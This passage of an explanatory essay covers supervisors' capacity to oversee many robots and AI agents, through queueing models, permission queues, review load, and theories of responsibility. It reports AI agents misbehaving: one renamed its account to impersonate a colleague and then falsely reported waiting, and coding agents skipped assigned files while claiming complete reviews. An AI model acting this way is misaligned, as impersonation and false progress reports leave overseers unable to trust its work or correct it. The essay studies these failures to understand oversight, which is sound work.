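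Guessing would be right about half the time, so the weaker results are only a modest improvement. The reported accuracy may also be too high. The researchers tried every combination of seven measurements and reported the best, and they split the data at random, so the same pilot could appear in both the training and the test data. This leaves it uncertain how well the classifier would work for a new pilot. Because of the pandemic, pilots gave their commands aloud to a researcher who operated the controls, so the task differed somewhat from a real pilot's work.

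Chandarana and colleagues hope to use such predictions during a flight, so that a pilot whose workload is becoming critical can hand some drones to a colleague. This should help when one pilot is overloaded, but much less when a storm or a closed airspace overloads every pilot at once. The study does not establish that 12 drones is a safe number, because every pilot had 12 and the researchers were trying to predict workload.

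### Rules that fix a number and rules that fix a wait

China's 2023 trial guidelines call for at least one remote safety person for every three fully autonomous taxis, Global Times reports, and local authorities must approve the use of remote staff. CSET's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that no final version had appeared online when the translation was published. In August 2026 China introduced its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated cars. It requires carmakers to build safety systems before they put such cars on the road, according to Cheng (2026) in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*.

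A rule of one person per three cars would be generous in the invented fleet. The 1,800 cars would require 600 assistants, who would be busy only 10 percent of the time on an ordinary day and could easily handle the blackout. But such light work brings the risks of boredom, and if all the cars stopped at once, two out of three would still have to wait. The rule also doesn't depend on how good the cars are, so a company whose cars rarely need help would have to employ as many people per car as one whose cars need it constantly.

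The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey's office published its findings, and therefore no required ratio. California instead limits response time. Starting in July 2026, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, requires companies to run a telephone line on which emergency workers can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. A company can meet this limit by having many staff or few requests. The limit also applies during a blackout, when a fixed ratio may not help.

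The 30-second limit covers calls from emergency workers but not requests from the cars. A firefighter whose way is blocked by a car should get an answer within 30 seconds, even if the car's own request is still in the queue.

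## One person supervising many AI agents

A remote assistant can often answer a robotaxi's question within seconds, but supervising AI agents takes longer because the supervisor usually has to read their output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, carry it out with tools, observe the result and repeat.

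The terms of the fan-out equation also apply to AI agents. Neglect time is how long an agent works usefully and safely with nobody checking on it. Interaction time is mostly spent reading, since the supervisor has to work out what the agent did, whether the work is correct, and what to tell the agent next.

In *Your parallel Agent limit*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) plans two-hour sessions with three agents and gives each a task whose result he can review in half an hour. If the two hours are neglect time and the half hour is interaction time, his fan-out is 120/30 + 1, or five. Under the repairman model, four such agents would keep him busy 69 percent of the time, and finished work would wait an average of 24 minutes for review. His own limit is three or four agents, which is close to what the old equations predict.

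### Where agents differ from robots

A supervisor can see that a stopped robot needs help, but an AI agent can go wrong and keep working. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who glanced at its status would have thought the colleague was slow to respond.

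Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and a visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the agents' own records contained evidence of the error before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. *FeatureArc* (2026), a test of coding agents that build software in stages, found the same weakness. In 94.9 percent of cases, agents never noticed the earlier error after a stage failed.

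An agent whose errors take time to show has two neglect times, one ending when an error enters its work and the other when the error becomes visible. In a 100-minute run, the error might enter at minute 18 and become visible at minute 85. A supervisor who waits for visible trouble will think the agent can work alone for 85 minutes, although everything it did in the last 67 of those minutes may rest on the error. These figures come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often agents fail.

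Asking an agent whether it has finished the job properly is also an unreliable check. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 percent of runs. In 80 percent of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

Agents also have no motors or wheels to limit how often they need checking. Suppose the supervisor's ten warehouse robots are replaced by ten coding agents, which each work for 9 minutes and then hand over something that takes her a minute to check. If a new model does the same work in 3 minutes, fan-out falls from ten to four. She still checks one piece of work per minute, so she gets as much done with four fast agents as with ten slow ones. But if her employer keeps all ten, they can produce two and a half times as much as she can check.

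The number of agents can also grow during the work. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature that lets one lead agent delegate tasks to others working in parallel. In the repairman model, the number of machines is fixed, so a long queue slows the arrival of new requests. The queue no longer has this effect if a lead agent can start more agents while the supervisor is still reading the first agents' work.

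### A queue for permission

One way to limit the reading is to have agents ask permission only for certain actions. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes software that enforces such rules while an agent runs, and works through the example of an agent that places purchase orders:

1. The company decides that a manager must approve any order of €50,000 or more.
2. Before the agent places an order, the software checks the amount. If the rule applies, it holds the order and sends a request to the managers.
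3. A manager can approve, refuse or change the order. After a refusal the agent makes a new plan, and a changed order goes through the check again.
4. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the software denies the order and ends the run.

Besanson treats these requests as a shared queue, using the Erlang C formula from the queueing section. He defines the request rate λ per agent, so for n agents we have to multiply it by n. With c supervisors who each finish m requests per minute, the mean wait is

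(chance of having to wait) / (c × m − n × λ)

If each agent sends a request every 9 minutes on average, and the supervisor takes an average of one minute to answer it, the mean wait before she starts on a request is 7.5 seconds with one agent and 8 minutes with eight. With nine agents, their combined requests arrive as fast as she can answer them, and the queue grows without limit.

Besanson calls oversight ineffective when the mean wait exceeds the "reversibility window", the time before an action becomes harder or more expensive to undo. If the window is 10 minutes, a person supervising eight agents passes this test, but a person supervising nine fails. Even with eight agents, some requests will wait longer than the mean.

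The repairman model fits a small fleet better, as it did for the warehouse robots, because an agent in SARC stops while it waits for a ruling. Under this model, the mean wait is 1.3 minutes for eight agents and stays below 10 minutes for up to 19. Besanson's test is therefore stricter than necessary when a few agents share a supervisor, and about right for hundreds of agents with many supervisors.

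Denial by default changes what happens when a supervisor is overloaded. In the 2008 drone experiment, a distracted supervisor of the most automated version let mistakes through, whereas SARC denies any purchase orders that a distracted supervisor fails to approve. This is a clear improvement when doing nothing is safe, but it is less helpful when an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new server, because stopping could be worse than carrying on.

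Besanson also suggests telling agents the rules in advance, so that they propose fewer actions that need a ruling. He argues that halving the requests in an overloaded queue helps more than hiring, but this depends on the size of the team. With one supervisor and eight agents, halving the requests cuts the mean wait from 8 minutes to 48 seconds, while adding a second supervisor cuts it to 15 seconds. In a team of twenty supervisors, halving the requests would help more than adding one supervisor. Besanson tested SARC only in simulation, so it is unclear how carefully real managers would read the requests.

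### Review load and review capacity

A permission queue covers only the actions that a rule singles out. Somebody may still have to read the finished work, and Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, offers a simple test of whether they can:

number of items × review time per item ≤ review time available

Seven of the coding agents hand over 42 items an hour. At a minute each, reading them takes 42 of the supervisor's 60 minutes. If each item took two minutes, she would need 84 minutes an hour, so she would have to skip some items or skim them all. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that having less time per item lowers quality. When a promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

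More accurate agents don't necessarily reduce the time a supervisor spends on each item. Naito divides that time into working out what kind of statement one is reading, judging whether it is right, and taking any action it requires. Accuracy mainly shortens the judging, partly because people check less when errors are rare. A reviewer still has to work out whether a sentence is a measured fact or a guess, and may still have to reply to a report after accepting it.

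Knowing which items need a person can also reduce the amount of work people have to review. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both 76 percent reliable, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

Naito's main argument is about growth. Suppose the load starts at W and grows by a share g each year, while capacity starts at K and grows by a fixed amount, aK, each year. The load exceeds capacity after t years when

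W × (1 + g)ᵗ > K × (1 + at)

The load grows exponentially and capacity grows linearly, so the load eventually exceeds capacity. If the seven agents' output grows by 30 percent a year and capacity stays the same, the supervisor's reading time rises from 42 minutes per hour to the full 60 in about 16 months. Adding a second supervisor doubles capacity but delays the limit by only another 2.6 years. If output grew by 15 percent a year from the start, one supervisor would reach the limit in 31 months.

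Naito's argument is about patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone may submit work and AI makes submissions easy to produce. An employer, by contrast, can decide how many agents to run. The argument applies to agents only if the employer lets their output grow unchecked, for example by buying faster models without adding reviewers. Naito also assumes the growth rates rather than measuring them.

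*Flow-by-Flow* proposes limiting the work that enters review. It caps the total reading time, estimated from things a computer can count, such as pages and references, so nobody has to judge the content first. A software team could similarly limit how many lines of agent-written code each reviewer receives per day. In Naito's simulations, this design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. In most runs, however, that advantage disappeared if the design's effect on the load faded within about six years.

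### Missed errors return as work

Reading faster keeps the load within capacity only if errors don't come back later. In Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a team receives tasks at random and can do them by hand or have AI write a first draft. With AI, the team's time per task is

review time + (repair time, if the review missed an error)

In the paper's main example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing each task but misses an error in 15 percent of them, and each missed error takes about 2 hours 20 minutes to repair on average. The average time per task is therefore 51 minutes, 15 percent less than by hand.

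Whether tasks wait less is another matter. For a single server with random arrivals, the mean wait is

λ × (mean of the squared times) / (2 × (1 − λ × mean time))

where λ is the number of tasks per hour. Squaring gives the rare long jobs a great deal of weight. The mean of the squared times is 1.10 by hand and 1.63 with AI, even though the AI route is faster on average.

| Tasks per hour | Mean wait by hand (minutes) | Mean wait with AI (minutes) |
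|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 297 | 187 |

AI therefore lengthens the queue when the team has time to spare and shortens it when the team is nearly overloaded. At about 0.76 tasks per hour, the queue is the same length with or without AI.

The size of this effect depends on how one counts repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo treat each task and its repair as a single job. If repairs came back later as separate jobs, the mean wait per job at 0.5 tasks per hour would be about 33 minutes, the same as for work done by hand. The longer waits at light loads are therefore partly a result of counting the task and repair together, but repairs add work under either method.

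A second result concerns how carefully people read. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that a reviewer looks at a draft, guesses the probability that it contains an error, and checks it only if that probability exceeds

θ / (κ × K)

Here θ is the harm from the delay that a unit of checking imposes on everything else in the queue, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the harm from an error that gets through. A busier queue raises θ, so more drafts go through unread. In one calculation, the threshold rose from about 11 percent to 33 percent as risky drafts became more common. The reviewer would then pass a draft unread even if she thought it had a 30 percent chance of being wrong. In the model, this is the best use of her time. If a missed error could injure someone, K should be far larger and the threshold far lower, but a reviewer whose employer counts only finished tasks may not give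 missed errors that much weight.

AI can stop an overloaded team's backlog from growing only if reviewing its output and making the expected repairs takes less time than doing the work by hand, and only if the team uses it for enough tasks. With 1.1 one-hour tasks arriving every hour, the team would have to send at least 61 percent of them through AI to keep up.

Repairs reduce fan-out in the same way. If one in ten of the coding agents' outputs contains a hidden error that later takes the supervisor 20 minutes to fix, each output takes an average of 3 minutes of her time instead of 1, and fan-out falls from ten to four. Timing her reviews would not reveal this, because each review would still take one minute, and someone else might end up making the repairs.

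### How well people check agents' work

These models treat checking as something that works better the longer it lasts. The evidence on real people is less comforting.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work. Most gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they saw little need to watch.

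The developers talked most about reviewing the agents' code. Several found it harder to understand than their own, and there was a lot of it. After asking an agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to read everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. Three rounds of fixes can therefore mean four full readings. To save time, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, or assumed the agent had followed its stated plan.

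One developer said an agent began doing "random things" after 30 minutes to an hour. That gives a rough neglect time for mid-2025, but agents have improved a great deal since. The burden of reading their output is likely to last longer, since an agent that can work alone for a day may hand over a day's worth of code.

#### Finding the error in an agent's log

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps as it goes. Twelve people gave it three tasks at the same time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

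The researchers then designed a new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Another twelve people found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The sample was small, but the result suggests a problem with the fan-out equation. A shorter interaction time raises the calculated fan-out even if people are no better at catching mistakes, so an employer could use the new display to justify assigning more agents to each person.

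#### Confident and wrong

The clearest evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the provided checks fail, and in two it contained a silent defect, an error the checks missed. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

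People missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Each person supervised only one agent, so neither a queue nor divided attention can explain the misses.

People who knew the programming language better caught more of the silent defects. Beginners caught 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so an employer should not assume that people who use agents every day are good at checking them.

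People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing what they had found, so five more minutes of reading might not have caught the rest. Even so, basing fan-out on review time is risky, because the equation would assign more agents to people who miss more defects. If each agent worked for 20 minutes between reviews, the shorter review time would give a fan-out of 4.4 and the longer one 2.9.

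An employer could misread activity logs in a similar way. People who caught a defect spent 62 percent of the task not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 percent for people who missed it. In the 2008 drone experiment, researchers had counted inactivity as a sign that people had not noticed a problem.

People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group was very small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, a supervisor whose agents are usually right will be least careful when one of them makes a mistake.

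### Four agents or dozens

Osmani's limit of three or four agents comes from his own work. He says that six half-supervised agents look more productive than three, but that three produce more code he is willing to use. He repeats a remark by the programmer Simon Willison that running four agents in parallel until 11 a.m. leaves a person worn out for the day. These are two people's impressions, but they suggest that four agents may be manageable for a morning and too many for a full day, a difference the queueing models leave out.

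*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how one researcher directed dozens of AI agents that wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

One researcher was enough mainly because a proof checker verified the work. In a computer-checked proof, every step must follow strict rules, and a program rejects any step that breaks them. A faulty step can therefore go back to an agent without a person reading it. The researcher still has to check that the formal statement is Fermat's theorem, but that takes a few lines of reading however many agents work on the proof. In the terms used for robot swarms, this check is constant effort, unlike reading each agent's work.

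Few jobs have such a checker. Reid and colleagues consider software unusual because programs can test its outputs, whereas a legal document needs a qualified person to assess it. Naito likewise limits the argument about review load to work that a machine can't verify. But ordinary software, though easier to check than a legal document, is harder to check than a formal proof. A proof checker examines every step, while a test tries only the cases that somebody thought of. That is how every silent defect in the 36-person experiment passed. When agents write the tests, they can repeat their mistakes in them. In *FeatureArc*, the agents' checks covered all the requirements in 68.4 percent of stages, and a check for the right requirement could still be written with the wrong expected answer.

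A second AI system can do some of the reading. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 65 defects in scientific software. Automated checks stopped 18, and an AI reviewer stopped 46 of the other 47. The researchers compared several models as reviewers, and the one they chose caught the most defects but also rejected the most correct changes, 40 out of 69. That many false alarms is tolerable if agents deal with them, but it would overwhelm a person who had to read each one. Naito objects that an AI reviewer also needs checking if a person is accountable for the result. One way to check it is to plant defects, which takes a supervisor much less time than reading everything, though real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

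Even a perfect check of the result would not cover what agents do along the way. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" never changed the name back. If it had obtained the code and started the server as instructed, it would have passed a check of the finished task, and the account would still have had the wrong name.

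## What an overloaded supervisor could have prevented

After an accident, an investigator wants to know whether the supervisor could have reached the machine in time. A fan-out of ten shows only that she has enough time in an hour to do all the work. The investigator can use the repairman model to estimate the answer on average. A supervisor with ten warehouse robots will often be too late even if she makes no mistakes.

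### The preventable share

The preventable share is the fraction of requests that a supervisor who makes no mistakes would start handling before the deadline. Suppose the deadline is 2 minutes after a robot calls, and she helps the robots in the order they call. She notices every call immediately, never pauses while a robot is waiting, and fixes each fault at the first attempt.

When a robot calls the supervisor, it joins any queue the others have formed. In a fleet of N robots, let Qₖ be the chance that k of the other N − 1 are out of action at that moment. In the repairman model, Qₖ equals the share of time that k robots would be out of action in a fleet of N − 1, so the earlier formula for Pₖ gives Qₖ when N − 1 replaces N.

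The supervisor has to finish k requests before she can start on the new one. While she is busy, the number she finishes in d minutes follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events that occur at a steady average rate. Its mean here is d/IT. She is too late if she finishes fewer than k requests in that time, and the chance of this is

Lₖ = sum from j = 0 to k − 1 of e^(−d/IT) × (d/IT)ʲ/j!

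Weighting each Lₖ by how often a robot finds k others ahead of it gives

preventable share = 1 − (sum from k = 1 to N − 1 of Qₖ × Lₖ)

| Robots | Mean wait (minutes) | Reached too late | Preventable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 9% | 91% |
| 7 | 1.0 | 18% | 82% |
| 9 | 1.6 | 31% | 69% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 39% | 61% |
| 15 | 5.3 | 82% | 18% |

These figures assume no mistakes, so a real supervisor would reach fewer robots in time.

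With ten robots, the mean wait is almost exactly as long as the deadline, but individual waits vary widely. Some 22 percent of the robots get help at once, 39 percent wait more than 2 minutes, and 11 percent wait more than 5. A fleet of nine robots would pass Besanson's test for AI agents, which compares the mean wait with the time available, even though the supervisor would reach 31 percent of them too late.

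An employer who wanted the supervisor to reach at least 95 percent of requests in time could give her only three robots, which would keep her busy 29 percent of the time. If every robot had the shorter, 30-second deadline of the warehouse accident, a supervisor with ten robots would reach two thirds of requests too late.

### Each robot but not all of them

When robots 4 and 7 called for help at the same time, the supervisor could have reached either within 30 seconds, but it doesn't follow that she could have reached both. Under a common definition in logic, a person can bring something about if some course of action open to her guarantees it. The supervisor could guarantee help for either robot by going to it, but no course of action guaranteed help for both.

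The mistake is easy to make with a larger fleet, because "for every robot, there is a plan that saves it" sounds like "there is a single plan that saves every robot." The first can be true when the second is false.

The same step from each to all causes trouble for duties. Suppose we accept four claims:

1. The supervisor ought to help robot 4 within 30 seconds.
2. She ought to help robot 7 within 30 seconds.
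3. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
4. If she ought to do both, she can do both.

Since she cannot do both, at least one claim must be false. Philosophers call the third claim the principle of agglomeration, and the fourth is an instance of "ought" implies "can". *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* calls this one of the most common arguments against the existence of moral dilemmas. People who use it keep the two general principles and conclude that the supervisor never had both duties.

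The philosopher Bernard Williams instead rejected agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. In his 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*, he argued that moral conflicts are real and that the logic of "ought" should allow for them. He returned to the subject in 1985, pointing out that the principle that "ought" implies "can" does not rule out conflicts by itself (Fives 2024). Agamemnon might be obliged to sacrifice his daughter and also obliged not to, and a contradiction arises only if we combine these into a single obligation to do both.

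Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's view of conflict but thinks that rejecting agglomeration in every case is too crude, and allows duties to add up when the principle that "ought" implies "can" permits it. This suits the warehouse better. If robot 4 calls at nine o'clock and robot 7 at ten past, the supervisor can and ought to help both. If she helps only one, she shouldn't be able to excuse herself by saying that she had a duty to help each but no duty to help both.

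These views differ on what the supervisor owes the injured worker. If her duty to help robot 7 ended when robot 4 needed help, she has nothing to answer for. If she still had that duty, she might owe the worker an explanation even though she is not to blame. But none of these views supports blaming her for failing to help both robots at once.

### What blame for one missed robot can rest on

Whatever the supervisor did, either robot 4 or robot 7 would have gone without help, so her failure to help robot 7 cannot by itself show that she did anything wrong. A complaint against her has to be about her choice of which robot to help first.

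The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses the story of Sophie, whom a guard forces to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. Some philosophers call such a case symmetrical, because the same moral rule gives her equally strong reasons to save each child. If robots 4 and 7 were equally dangerous, the supervisor's choice would be symmetrical too, and she could not be wrong to prefer either one, though she could still be wrong to help neither.

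Two robots that need attention at once usually don't threaten equal harm. Suppose the supervisor dealt with robot 4, which was about to knock over a $200 crate, before robot 7, which was rolling towards a worker. If her screen showed both dangers, she could have chosen the better order without working any faster. If it showed two identical alerts, she had no reason to choose differently. The right comparison is between the expected harm of the order she chose and that of the best order available, given what she knew.

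*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) mathematically defines how blameworthy an action is relative to an alternative action, taking into account what each party knew. For the supervisor, the alternative must be another way of using the same minutes. Comparing her choice with helping both systems would blame her for not doing something impossible.

#### How people actually assign blame

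The public seems to give less weight to a person's ability to prevent a crash than this reasoning requires. In a study by Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, 250 people each read about one crash. A partly automated car had driven itself for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver did not. Depending on the version, the driver was paying attention, choosing a podcast, reading the news, or daydreaming.

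Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not hold them less responsible. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car an estimated 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer 56 points less. They held daydreaming drivers about as responsible as drivers who chose to read the news. One could defend blaming the news readers because they made themselves less able to respond, but the daydreamers had made no such choice. The study asked about responsibility in a broad sense, so some participants may have been rating the driver's role or legal position, and ability may matter less to those than to blame.

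How responsible people feel may depend more on having a choice than on being able to prevent the harm. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people each oversee one simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

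People with a single available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action also made better decisions in the earlier rounds, because that action was the right one. In the last round, though, nobody could have saved the drone by choosing differently. The participants could not have known this, so those with several options could reasonably feel that they had chosen badly.

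An overloaded supervisor is in a similar position. She has a real choice of which robot to help, so she may well feel responsible for the one she left, even when she could not have helped them all. If she said afterwards that she felt responsible, that would be weak evidence that she could have prevented the accident.

### Measuring a person's share with entropy

Besides asking whether the supervisor could have acted in time, we can ask how much her decisions affect what the machines do. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate this effect as a measure of causal responsibility, not of blame.

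The model uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. If an outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −(sum over all x of p(x) × log₂ p(x))

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let Y be what the machine recommends and X what the person decides. If we already know Y, the uncertainty that remains about X is the conditional entropy H(X|Y). The person's share is

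H(X|Y)/H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y))/H(X)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together. If she always follows the recommendation, knowing Y tells us X and her share is 0. If her decisions have nothing to do with the recommendation, her share is 1.

Suppose a warehouse robot recommends "stop" half the time and "carry on" the other half, and the supervisor follows 90 percent of the recommendations of each kind. H(X) is 1 bit and H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits, so her share is 47 percent, even though she overrules only one recommendation in ten. The share therefore does not measure how often she overrules the robot. Nor does it measure whether she is right to do so, since someone who ignored the robot and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 percent.

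Douer and Meyer apply the model to an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless, and an operator who has separate evidence and makes the final decision. They assume that the operator knows how accurate the weapon is, combines all the evidence perfectly, and considers each kind of mistake as serious as the designers do. They measure accuracy by sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and for harmless objects. If the weapon's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20 percent, and at three times it is close to zero. The operator could still overrule any of the weapon's classifications, but would seldom have a good reason to.

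A person with the final say may have little influence, even if they supervise only one machine and have plenty of time.

#### Computed, measured and felt responsibility

The formula assumes a perfectly rational person. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested it with real people. In one experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors who judged products by the length of a rectangle on the screen. Defective products tended to have longer rectangles, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed an automatic system's verdict, which was also sometimes wrong. Each student did 100 trials with an accurate system and 100 with an inaccurate one, and the first 50 with each were mainly practice. Half the students had an easy version of the task, which made them accurate inspectors, and half had a hard one.

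The researchers computed each person's ideal share from the model, then applied the same formula to what the students actually did. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7. In another experiment, 30 more students did the hard version with two accurate systems. One used the same weights for mistakes as the students did, while the other was so strongly biased toward catching defects that it gave a red light for 65 percent of the good products.

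| Student | System | Computed share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Inaccurate | Accurate (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Inaccurate | Accurate, with many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

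The computed and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, but this comes from only six averages, and the two shares differ widely where an inaccurate student worked with an accurate system. These students should have left nearly everything to the system. They relied too much on their own eyes and did worse than if they had always obeyed the light, so a large share can be a sign of bad supervision.

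People's sense of responsibility followed their measured share fairly closely. It seemed to depend mainly on how good they thought the system was, and less on how much they had contributed.

Colleagues and managers may judge differently. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied an Israeli dairy where sensors report when a milk tank is empty and the operator then starts a cleaning cycle. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors wrongly reports that a full tank is empty. If the operator believes the report, detergent ruins the milk.

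The operator can climb up and look, but this delays production and costs 750 shekels on average, while ruining the milk costs 5,040. The sensor is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the expected cost of cleaning without looking is about 11 shekels, compared with 748 for checking. The best policy is to always trust the sensor, so the operator's computed share of responsibility is zero.

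The researchers described such an accident to five people at the dairy. A control-room operator thought the worker had mostly acted correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held the worker fully or almost fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed. Some of them argued that the worker should have called the shift supervisor, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier. This is a fair objection to the figure of zero, because the model includes only two options, obeying and checking in person.

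Five people are too few to show what managers in general think, but a laboratory experiment with pairs supports the pattern. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), one person in each pair worked with an automated system while the other watched. The observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when they judged how responsible the user was.

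### Adding the chance of being too late

Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model ignores time. It therefore assigns the same share of responsibility to an operator who must approve each shot and to one who can only veto it, although a late response keeps the weapon from firing in the first case and lets it fire in the second.

We can add lateness to the model with the preventable share. This extension is not Douer and Meyer's. Suppose the supervisor's decision takes effect if she reaches the robot in time, and the robot follows its own recommendation if she does not. Let Z be the action that takes effect and s the preventable share. Assume that her chance of being late does not depend on what she or the robot would decide. Her share becomes

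s × H(X|Y)/H(Z)

The numerator includes only the requests she can reach, because the robot alone decides the rest. H(Z) is never smaller than s × H(X), so including the chance of delay cannot raise her share. In the earlier example, "stop" and "carry on" are equally common whoever decides, so H(Z) stays at 1 bit and her share is 47 percent multiplied by s.

| Robots | Preventable share | Supervisor's share of the outcome |
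|---|---|---|
| No delays | 100% | 47% |
| 7 | 82% | 38% |
| 10 | 61% | 28% |
| 15 | 18% | 9% |

Her judgement is equally good in every row. Her share falls because her employer has given her more robots.

We should use the preventable share here rather than the fraction of requests she actually reached, because otherwise a supervisor could reduce her share of the responsibility by neglecting more robots. The preventable share lets us compare her record with that of someone who made no mistakes. If she has ten robots and reaches half of their requests too late, about 39 of every 100 requests would have been late anyway, and roughly 11 are late because of her.

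A low share also does not prove that she played no part in a particular accident, because the entropy measure describes how strongly her decisions influence the robots over many requests. Under the legal test for causes described earlier, the fact that nobody reached robot 7 can still be one of the accident's causes.

### When the averages mislead

The preventable share of 61 percent depends on several assumptions that may not hold in a real warehouse, including that robots call for help independently. If a power cut stops all ten at once and each needs a minute of help, the supervisor can start on only three within 2 minutes, at minutes 0, 1 and 2, so the preventable share for that event is 30 percent. Linked requests can also make her job easier. If robot 4 has stalled in an aisle and blocked robot 7, freeing robot 4 may free both.

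Another assumption is that she helps robots in the order they call. Suppose three robots have already passed their deadlines and done all the harm they will do, and two more have just called. If she takes them in order, she reaches the new ones after 3 and 4 minutes, both too late. If she helps the new ones first, she reaches both in time, and the other three only stand still for longer. A supervisor who sorts requests by urgency can do better than the 61 percent in the table.

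With ten robots, no order of answering calls can raise the preventable share above 89.5 percent unless the supervisor interrupts jobs or knows in advance how long they will take. She is already helping another robot when 78 percent of calls come in. The chance that her current job will last more than another 2 minutes is e^(−2), or 14 percent, so about 10.5 percent of calls are bound to wait too long. If she can quickly make a robot safe by pressing a button and repair it later, she loses little by interrupting a job and could reach almost all of the robots in time. An investigator should therefore ask which controls she had before using any of these figures.

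#### From the average to one accident

Even an accurate average does not show whether she could have reached robot 7 on the day of the accident. That depends heavily on how many robots were already waiting ahead of it.

| Robots ahead when a robot calls | Chance of help within 2 minutes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 5% |

These chances hold for any fleet size, as long as helping a robot takes a minute on average and the supervisor answers calls in order. She could have reached robot 7 in time if no robot was ahead of it, even though she had too many robots overall, but almost certainly not if five were ahead.

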